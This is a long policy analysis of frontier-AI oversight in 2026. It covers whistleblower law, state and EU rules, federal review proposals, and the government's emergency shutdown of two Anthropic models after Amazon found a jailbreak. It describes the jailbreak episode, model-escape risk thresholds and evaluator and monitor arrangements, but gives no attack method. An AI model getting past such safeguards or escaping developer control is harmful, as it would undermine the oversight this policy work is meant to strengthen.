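In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired wrote to the Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking information to the press and said they had worked with outside organisations within the company's norms at the time. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The three warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. This is their side of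 the dispute, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for firing them. But even a justified dismissal can silence other employees if they cannot tell which conduct led to it. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. The November pilot includes METR, which suggests that OpenAI did not end that work.

California's SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. Frontier developers may not punish employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. A catastrophic risk is one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed the employee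 anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and brief their officers and directors on the reports every quarter, which gives the board information that management might not want to share.

The law protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or certain colleagues who can deal with the problem. It does not list outside evaluators. An engineer who tells an embedded METR employee about a failing monitor may therefore have less legal protection than one who tells the attorney general, although embedded evaluation depends on such conversations. A developer could close this gap by promising in a contract not to punish anyone for speaking candidly to its evaluators.

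In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and extends to contractors and former employees. But it applies only to breaches of the law, and a model can be dangerous even when no law has been broken. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if no other law forbids the conduct. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double their lost pay, and companies could not make employees sign these rights away.

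Companies can also act without waiting for Congress. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy that widens its internal reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might violate its Responsible Scaling Policy. Asking an informal question is easier than making a formal accusation, so employees may raise doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. But the answer still comes from inside the company, and an employee who distrusts it needs an outside authority that can act.

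## What review by governments has been enacted or proposed?

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws on frontier models. None requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and only the EU's lets an authority take a model off the market afterwards. Companies and members of Congress have proposed federal reviews that would go further, but Congress has not passed any of them.

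### Laws already passed

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the day they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and outside evaluators' role in it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if a life is in immediate danger.

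SB 53 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation, but it gives no state official the power to block a model's release. It sets no minimum level of safety. Instead, it legally requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that writes vague promises faces less legal risk than one that writes precise ones.

In an early dispute over vague wording, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyber capability, and its framework seemed to require extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, which it judged this model could not do. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have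 become public, and a $1 million penalty would be very small for a company of OpenAI's size.

New York has enacted the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, without the ban. New York's law is still stricter than California's in some ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. The Illinois legislature has since passed SB 315, which adds independent audits that the other two states lack, as IAPP's *A view from DC* noted.

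The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

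Under the Code, a developer defines in advance which risks it will accept, and goes ahead only if the model stays within those limits with a safety margin. The developer normally brings in outside evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones. It gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time the model reaches the market, though it may deliver the full version up to 15 working days late if it supplies an interim one. The AI Office does not have to read or approve the report before customers get the model.

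The Commission's powers come afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, just after the break-in at Hugging Face, it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a far heavier penalty than California's, but the Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier developer yet.

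### Two company blueprints

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal law in June 2026. Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), review would work as follows:

1. Congress makes CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, permanent. It gives the centre money, faster hiring and access to classified computers.
2. Once CAISI has enough expertise and staff, the law requires developers to submit their most capable models to it before public release.
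3. CAISI tests the model and its safeguards within a period fixed by law, and recommends changes.
4. The developer decides whether to release the model, and publishes the findings and its response to them.
5. If CAISI has not finished in time, the developer may release the model without penalty.

OpenAI writes in the same document that no single company should decide the pace of AI. Its plan nonetheless leaves each release decision to the company that built the model, because OpenAI does not want a "single institutional gatekeeper". The public would learn when a developer had rejected CAISI's advice, which is not guaranteed now. Evaluators certified by CAISI would also periodically examine internal use, security and progress towards self-improvement, whether or not a release was planned.

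The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the blueprint's list of duties is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites. OpenAI does say that CAISI should take on new duties gradually, but it does not say who decides that CAISI is ready. The mandatory tests will not start until someone makes that decision.

Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would then read the unredacted report, examine the strongest models and publish its own view, including any disagreement. A government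 agency would check the record for four faults:

- Required reports or evaluations are missing.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

Any of these faults would let the agency seek fines or bar the developer from releasing further frontier models until the developer corrected it. In extreme cases the agency could restrict a model already on sale. Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency, such as making it sue first or forbidding it to act on its own opinion of the risk.

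Under Anthropic's plan, too little time for testing counts against the developer, while under OpenAI's it counts against the agency. But Anthropic's plan does not tie the evaluator's work to a release date, so the agency might find a fault months after customers have started using the model.

### Powers for emergencies

The main House bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), each very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend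 the model's development or deployment.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's safety practices are adequate. An auditor of a merely large developer would check only that the developer follows the framework it chose. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, reports that the threshold for "very large" is $5 billion in revenue and that the maximum civil penalty for defying an emergency order is $10 million. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants officials to have tools to press a company to fix weaknesses before they become emergencies.

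On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill also relies on outside evaluators and a 72-hour deadline. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. If they reported an imminent risk, Commerce could stop the model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

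In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) pointed to further obstacles. The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators could vouch for their own qualifications, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Hashim found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and automated research, though.

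Anthropic asked for less in its draft bill than it had in June, when it suggested licensing evaluators and assigning them to developers at random in high-stakes cases. It had some reason to fear giving an official broad discretion, because the government had used export controls that summer to shut down two of its models. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, called the draft a starting point that left out much of what the company wants. Cimino argued, in remarks quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model and could act quickly, as they do over urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answered that in such workplace cases a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. He thinks frontier AI needs at least that, because some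 mistakes may be permanent.

### Proposals to act earlier

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed Reuters' account of the terms. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published any text and were still arguing about how much power the government would get and who would run the tests.

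Amodei's outline of 30 November goes furthest of the plans from industry. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, described its five parts. A developer would assess a frontier model's risks when training or internal use begins, without waiting for a release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Evaluators would work inside developers, as bank examiners work inside banks. The other two parts are the waiting period and a rule that stops models whose capabilities have outgrown their safety and security. Parekh considers this close to a licence to train, since the government could act without imminent danger. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's draft bill had made imminent danger a condition for government action.

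The waiting period is unusual because it would apply to any significantly more capable model, without anyone having to prove that the model is dangerous. Over six generations, a wait of 60 to 90 days adds up to 360 to 540 days, compared with 84 days under Anthropic's own rule. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could continue the research during the wait. A court would have to settle what "significantly more capable" means, and a developer could try to stay below that threshold by releasing many small improvements.

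Anthropic is trying out parts of the plan on itself. Its 14-day wait exempts safety and security work. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. A six-week delay is a real disadvantage in a close race, but Amodei calls these steps experiments, and Anthropic can end them at any time.

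Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, rather than leave the decision to a review. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. Somebody would still have to decide whether a particular model has the forbidden traits, so the argument over thresholds would continue, with much more at stake. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

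None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee, and any bill Congress has not passed will lapse when the current session ends in early January. Democrats will then control both houses but will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

| Law or plan | Who is covered | Who tests | Who can block | Standard for blocking | Deadline | Default |
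|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE (passed) | Large developers, above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Developer | Nobody | None | California: report by release day | Release |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developer; Commission may test | Commission, after release | Necessary and appropriate | Under the Code, report by release day, or up to 15 working days later | Release |
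| OpenAI blueprint | Most capable models | CAISI | Nobody | None | Fixed by law, length not given | Release if CAISI is late |
| Anthropic framework | Above 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending | Developer and independent evaluator | Agency, possibly through a court | One of four listed faults | Risk report every six months | Release |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large developers for full verification | Licensed verifier | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Referral within 72 hours | Work continues |
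| Leaked Anthropic draft | Frontier developers | Registered evaluator | Federal judge | Imminent risk to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage | Report within 72 hours | Release |
| Senate draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | In dispute | Government, subject to court challenge | Unsafe; details unsettled | Not published | Not published |
| Amodei outline | Companies at or near the frontier | Agency or licensed third party | Government, including training | Capability without matching safety | Wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days | No self-improvement work until the wait ends |
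| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligent and "precursor" systems | Unclear | The ban itself | Listed traits | None | Stop |

### How much turns on small clauses

Suppose every plan covers Larch, the invented developer, and outside testers again need 24 days to find the flaw in Larch 5's safeguards.

Under OpenAI's plan, if the law gives CAISI 21 days, Larch can release the model before anyone finds the flaw. With 28 days, the testers report the flaw, but Larch can still release the model if it publishes the finding and its response. Larch could also use up the review period by answering CAISI's questions slowly, unless the law pauses the period while CAISI waits. Anthropic's June framework would let an evaluator who got only 21 days complain of too little time, and the agency could act on that complaint alone.

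The leaked draft would probably let Larch 5 through. The flaw would help an attacker, but nobody knows of an attack in preparation, so Larch's lawyers would argue that nothing is imminent. Commerce would then have to show a judge that the likely damage exceeds $1 billion. A hacking campaign that shut down several hospitals and cost $400 million would not meet the threshold unless more than 50 people were likely to die or suffer serious injury.

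Cimino pointed out that the draft's figures come from California law. California uses them to define which risks a developer must assess and report, and those risks only have to be foreseeable and material. Anthropic's draft made the same figures a condition for stopping a model and added the word "imminent". A high threshold does little harm in a reporting rule, but in a rule for stopping models it prevents anyone from intervening in cases that fall below it.

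The drafts also differ in who has to sue. Under the Senate draft as Reuters described it, the government would block Larch 5 and Larch would have to go to court, so the model would normally stay off the market and Larch would lose revenue while the case ran. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to sue, and the model would stay on sale, exposing the public to the flaw, until the judge ruled.

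Federal proposals that override state law could undo existing protections. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state rules on frontier safety. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors narrowed an earlier, blanket override of state law to three functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the Act. Anthropic's June framework would override states only if the federal law were at least as strong as the framework's own toughest measures. Its October draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode concluded that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly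 set a minimum that states can exceed.

### Would regulation serve the companies that ask for it?

Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because large firms can spread the cost of lawyers and evaluators over more revenue. A paper by the legal scholar Mingdong He, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *He on the Form of an AI Rule* (2026), cites evidence from Europe's privacy law that compliance costs fall steadily as firms get bigger. It separates rules that forbid certain conduct from rules that license who may act, and concludes that licensing suits medicines but not frontier AI research. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that sceptics saw Anthropic's call in June for a pause mechanism,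 days after it filed to sell shares, as possible business strategy.

Supporters can answer that these plans exempt small companies. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a modest research budget would have no obligations under Anthropic's framework. The exemption helps less when a company has just grown large enough to challenge the leaders, because it would face the full cost of complying with fewer customers to pay for it.

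Sacks's charge fits Anthropic's October draft better than the November plan. A company can also capture regulation by making it weak, and the October draft would have let developers pay evaluators who needed no licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The November plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, a power that a company seeking only protection from rivals would be unlikely to request. Anthropic might still benefit if the agency came to rely on its staff and methods, so the rules on who appoints and pays the testers matter more than who proposed the law.

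### Could an agency do the work?

A government can require a review that its staff cannot carry out. AISI, which has tested frontier models for years, ran out of time when testing GPT-6 Astra, and CAISI would have to test every leading American model. OpenAI proposes building up CAISI first and letting developers go ahead when it falls behind. This would keep a backlog from delaying useful models, but developers would benefit if Congress underfunded CAISI. Congress could instead require review of fewer models, or let CAISI extend the deadline once if it gave written reasons.

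The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's plans rely on private evaluators, so the government doesn't have to hire all the experts itself. But few organisations can do this work, and METR already has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. PolicyRisk notes that the FRONTIER Act would have a congressional watchdog monitor whether there are enough verifiers. Mowshowitz warns that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. An agency with no experts of its own would struggle to tell a careful report from a lenient one, and would have little other evidence to offer a judge who gave the report no special weight.

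### Is it better to prepare society?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for different priorities in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will adopt it more slowly, and that the pace of adoption will set the pace of its effects. They urge reform of institutions and call society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Examples include better-protected software and earlier detection of disease outbreaks. Resilience helps whichever model an attacker uses, including a foreign one or one whose weights anyone can download, and it does not require officials to predict what a new model will do.

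OpenAI and Anthropic accept much of this, and their June plans both include spending on biological and cyber defence. Anthropic adds that these defences take years to build, while new frontier models now arrive within weeks of each other. A review that delays a dangerous model is worth having, even if it is imperfect, if serious harm could come before the defences are ready. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's effects to spread slowly, which would leave more time to prepare and less reason to give an agency power over every training run.

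The case for resilience is strongest for attacks from outside and much weaker for decisions inside a developer. Better defences at Hugging Face might also have limited the damage there. But if a company lets a flawed model work on its successor, hospitals and software firms cannot stop the successor from inheriting the flaw.

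## What happens when a government must act within days?

Congress had passed no law for stopping a dangerous AI model, so the US government used export law when it decided to stop two of them in June 2026. Officials had settled almost none of the procedure beforehand. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on a Friday afternoon, and by that night customers everywhere had lost access to the company's two newest models. The public regained access to one of them 19 days later.

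### The voluntary review

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how it should work:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
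2. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that defenders of critical infrastructure get the model early.

The order limits a review to a maximum of thirty days, so one could be finished in an afternoon. It has no provision for what happens if testers find something alarming. It also specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to apply for a licence under a different law.

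### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to hack. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

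Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy mentioned the finding and that the officials suggested taking it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

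Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The requirement applied "until further notice" (News Times, 2026), and breaking it could bring criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

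Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. An official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). On 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable stayed blocked until Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got it back the next day.

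By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and staff to help with testing.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

In his letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the problem. Trump's adviser David Sacks said publicly that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak.

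Officials may have had another reason for the export limits. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. Trust was already low. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable went on sale.

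Anthropic's later tests weakened the case for an emergency. Less capable models found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable to find. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and at least eight other models could do the same, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and two OpenAI models. These were the company's own tests, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, independently called the government's response "way out of line" with what the report contained. Other security experts wrote to the administration that rival models had the same weakness.

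The tests address the specific finding better than the worry behind it, which is that a filter that fails on a minor request may also fail on a serious one. Officials could not know that Friday which they were dealing with. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic could have offered to limit access for a weekend while both sides tested, which would have harmed it far less than the 19 days did.

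Many people suspected that an earlier dispute played a part in the export controls. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. "They screwed us," an administration official said of the company in Axios' *"They screwed us"* (2026). Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Another official said the government left other developers' models alone because none exceeded the level set by Mythos.

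Two weeks later, officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, even though Altman had just sat next to Trump at the G7 summit. This suggests that they were truly worried about hacking. But they made that request before OpenAI's launch, whereas they gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline after it had already launched. Commerce never fully explained its decision publicly, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that difference was due to the quarrel.

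### The episode against the seven parts

| Part | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Amazon's report, passed on by phone | A planned launch |
| Evidence | Amazon's report; Anthropic got only a verbal account | OpenAI's preview of its plans and the model's capabilities |
| Decision-maker | Commerce Secretary, at the president's direction | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices |
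| Deadline and default | 90 minutes, then off until further notice | No fixed date; limited access in the meantime |
| Enforcement | Criminal and civil penalties | None stated |
| Override | Licences and exemptions from Commerce | Reported case-by-case approval of customers |
| Amendment | Another letter | Further talks |

The legal standard was the weakest part. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. One lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Neither defines how well a model must resist jailbreaks. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could get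 around, which no developer knows how to build.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, objects that users see only a model's answers, never its weights or code. The essay also finds it odd that Commerce used a rule about particular countries to exclude all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries. Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify. He finds Commerce's claim of authority plausible but calls the letter "standardless".

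Anthropic had little practical chance to appeal. The 2018 export control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the ordinary court review of agency actions, though a company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on those grounds on 23 June. Anthropic chose to cooperate instead, according to HSF Kramer (2026). It was preparing to sell shares to the public and was losing business every day, so winning in court months later would have helped little.

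Only days earlier, Amodei had called for the government to have this kind of power. Anthropic repeated in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Critics such as Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, thought Amodei had brought the order on himself by talking up the dangers. Even if he did, that does not excuse the lack of a standard.

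### A licence in all but name

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked a developer to limit a model's release before launch. The next day, OpenAI began a preview with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the administration approved customers case by case. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

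OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, and legally it was, but a developer that has just watched a rival lose its best models in an evening will hesitate to refuse. One person told Axios that the Fable letter had created a "de-facto licensing regime" because companies would no longer dare cross the White House. An official said any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration first. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also uses the term "de facto" licensing.

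A licensing system normally has published criteria. The White House says it completed its framework by the August deadline, and on 4 August it went through the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. It decided not to publish the framework, as *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported. According to people briefed on the meetings, cited in Axios's *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It therefore excludes models with downloadable weights, although their release is irreversible.

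The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. In September the government released 132 pages, with nearly everything of substance blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. By November the administration had declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

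There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. If they were public, developers could train their models to pass them, and foreign governments could learn what the NSA fears most. But this doesn't justify hiding who decides, how long a review may take, or how a company can contest the result.

### Emergency orders that expire

An emergency power lets an official act at once on thin evidence. To keep emergency orders from becoming permanent by neglect, a legislature can make each one lapse on a fixed date unless someone else, usually a judge, renews it on fuller evidence. Temporary restraining orders in American federal courts work this way. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days, with one extension for good cause.

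Under a 14-day limit, the 12 June order would have lapsed on 26 June. To keep Fable blocked, Commerce would have had to show a judge Amazon's report and the government's own tests, and Anthropic could have answered that weaker models did the same things. Lutnick's partial permission also came on 26 June, so Mythos might not have returned any sooner. Fable might have returned four or five days earlier, or stayed blocked for reasons a judge had examined.

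Export law also allows temporary controls. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could put models of concern into a holding category for newly controlled items. Controls in that category last a year, which is a long time for a frontier model, and then expire unless Commerce extends or replaces them.

An expiry date could let a dangerous model return because an overworked agency missed a filing date. The law could reduce this risk by letting a judge grant a short extension while testing continues, as long as the agency explains what remains to be tested. Renewal could also become routine, so each one should require new evidence or a new explanation. A review is useful even after an order has lapsed. Someone independent of Commerce could publish, perhaps within 90 days, what officials knew when they acted and whether a milder step would have been enough.

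A government that must act within days can choose a measure milder than a shutdown only if that measure is already available. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the US government lacks both a trusted way to evaluate models and proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. It could, for instance, order a developer to block one technique, or to limit answers about hacking to customers whose identity the developer has checked, but the developer must have built those controls beforehand. Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, an order aimed at foreigners also shut out Americans, and allied organisations lost a tool they were using to find security flaws in their own systems.

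### A clock for reporting incidents

Amazon's warning reached the Treasury Secretary because an executive happened to be on the phone with the right people. A reporting rule would specify who receives such a warning, what it must contain and when it is due. California's ordinary 15-day limit would have been far too long for an event that began and ended within two days. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines by type of harm. A developer has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. This first report can be short and uncertain, with details added later, which suits a crisis.

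Axios found in September that the White House framework contains no public standard for reporting incidents. The state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. A rule limited to actual harm would also have excluded Amazon's finding, because nobody had used the jailbreak in an attack. The system would have to include reports of near misses and some way of sorting the urgent from the trivial.

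Anthropic has started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could someone else find it?

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first question, and officials with an agreed scale might have asked for a repair within days instead of a shutdown within 90 minutes. But developers have an interest in low scores, so a government laboratory should be able to score a jailbreak itself. The laboratory would also need the scale to be settled before the next emergency, because any threshold negotiated in a hurry between two angry parties will favour whoever has more power at the time.

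### Building capacity early

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI propose more general preparation. They start from the premise that AI could transform society within about ten years, and that nobody yet knows which rules it will need. This is the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described, made worse because a competent agency takes years to build. Winter and Bullock therefore want the government to prepare to regulate without yet restricting much. It would collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, share findings with allies, learn to test models before release, raise security standards for model weights, and write definitions that officials can update without a new statute. Winter and Bullock expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost and developers to face only negligible burdens.

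With such preparation, officials in June could have had a team that already knew Fable's safeguards and could compare Amazon's finding with other models over a weekend. But capacity alone would not have been enough. CAISI already existed, and nothing in the powers Lutnick cited required him to wait for its view before sending the letter. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

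The episode also shows a danger in the proposal. Congress wrote the 2018 export law as a flexible power over technologies it could not foresee, much as Winter and Bullock recommend. Officials then used it in a way that few people had expected, and Bullock himself thought that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". A flexible power is safer if the law sets an expiry date and the level of evidence required in advance, and provides for a court that can act quickly. The claim of negligible burdens is also too optimistic for mandatory testing, which can delay a launch.

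### What crisis exercises have found

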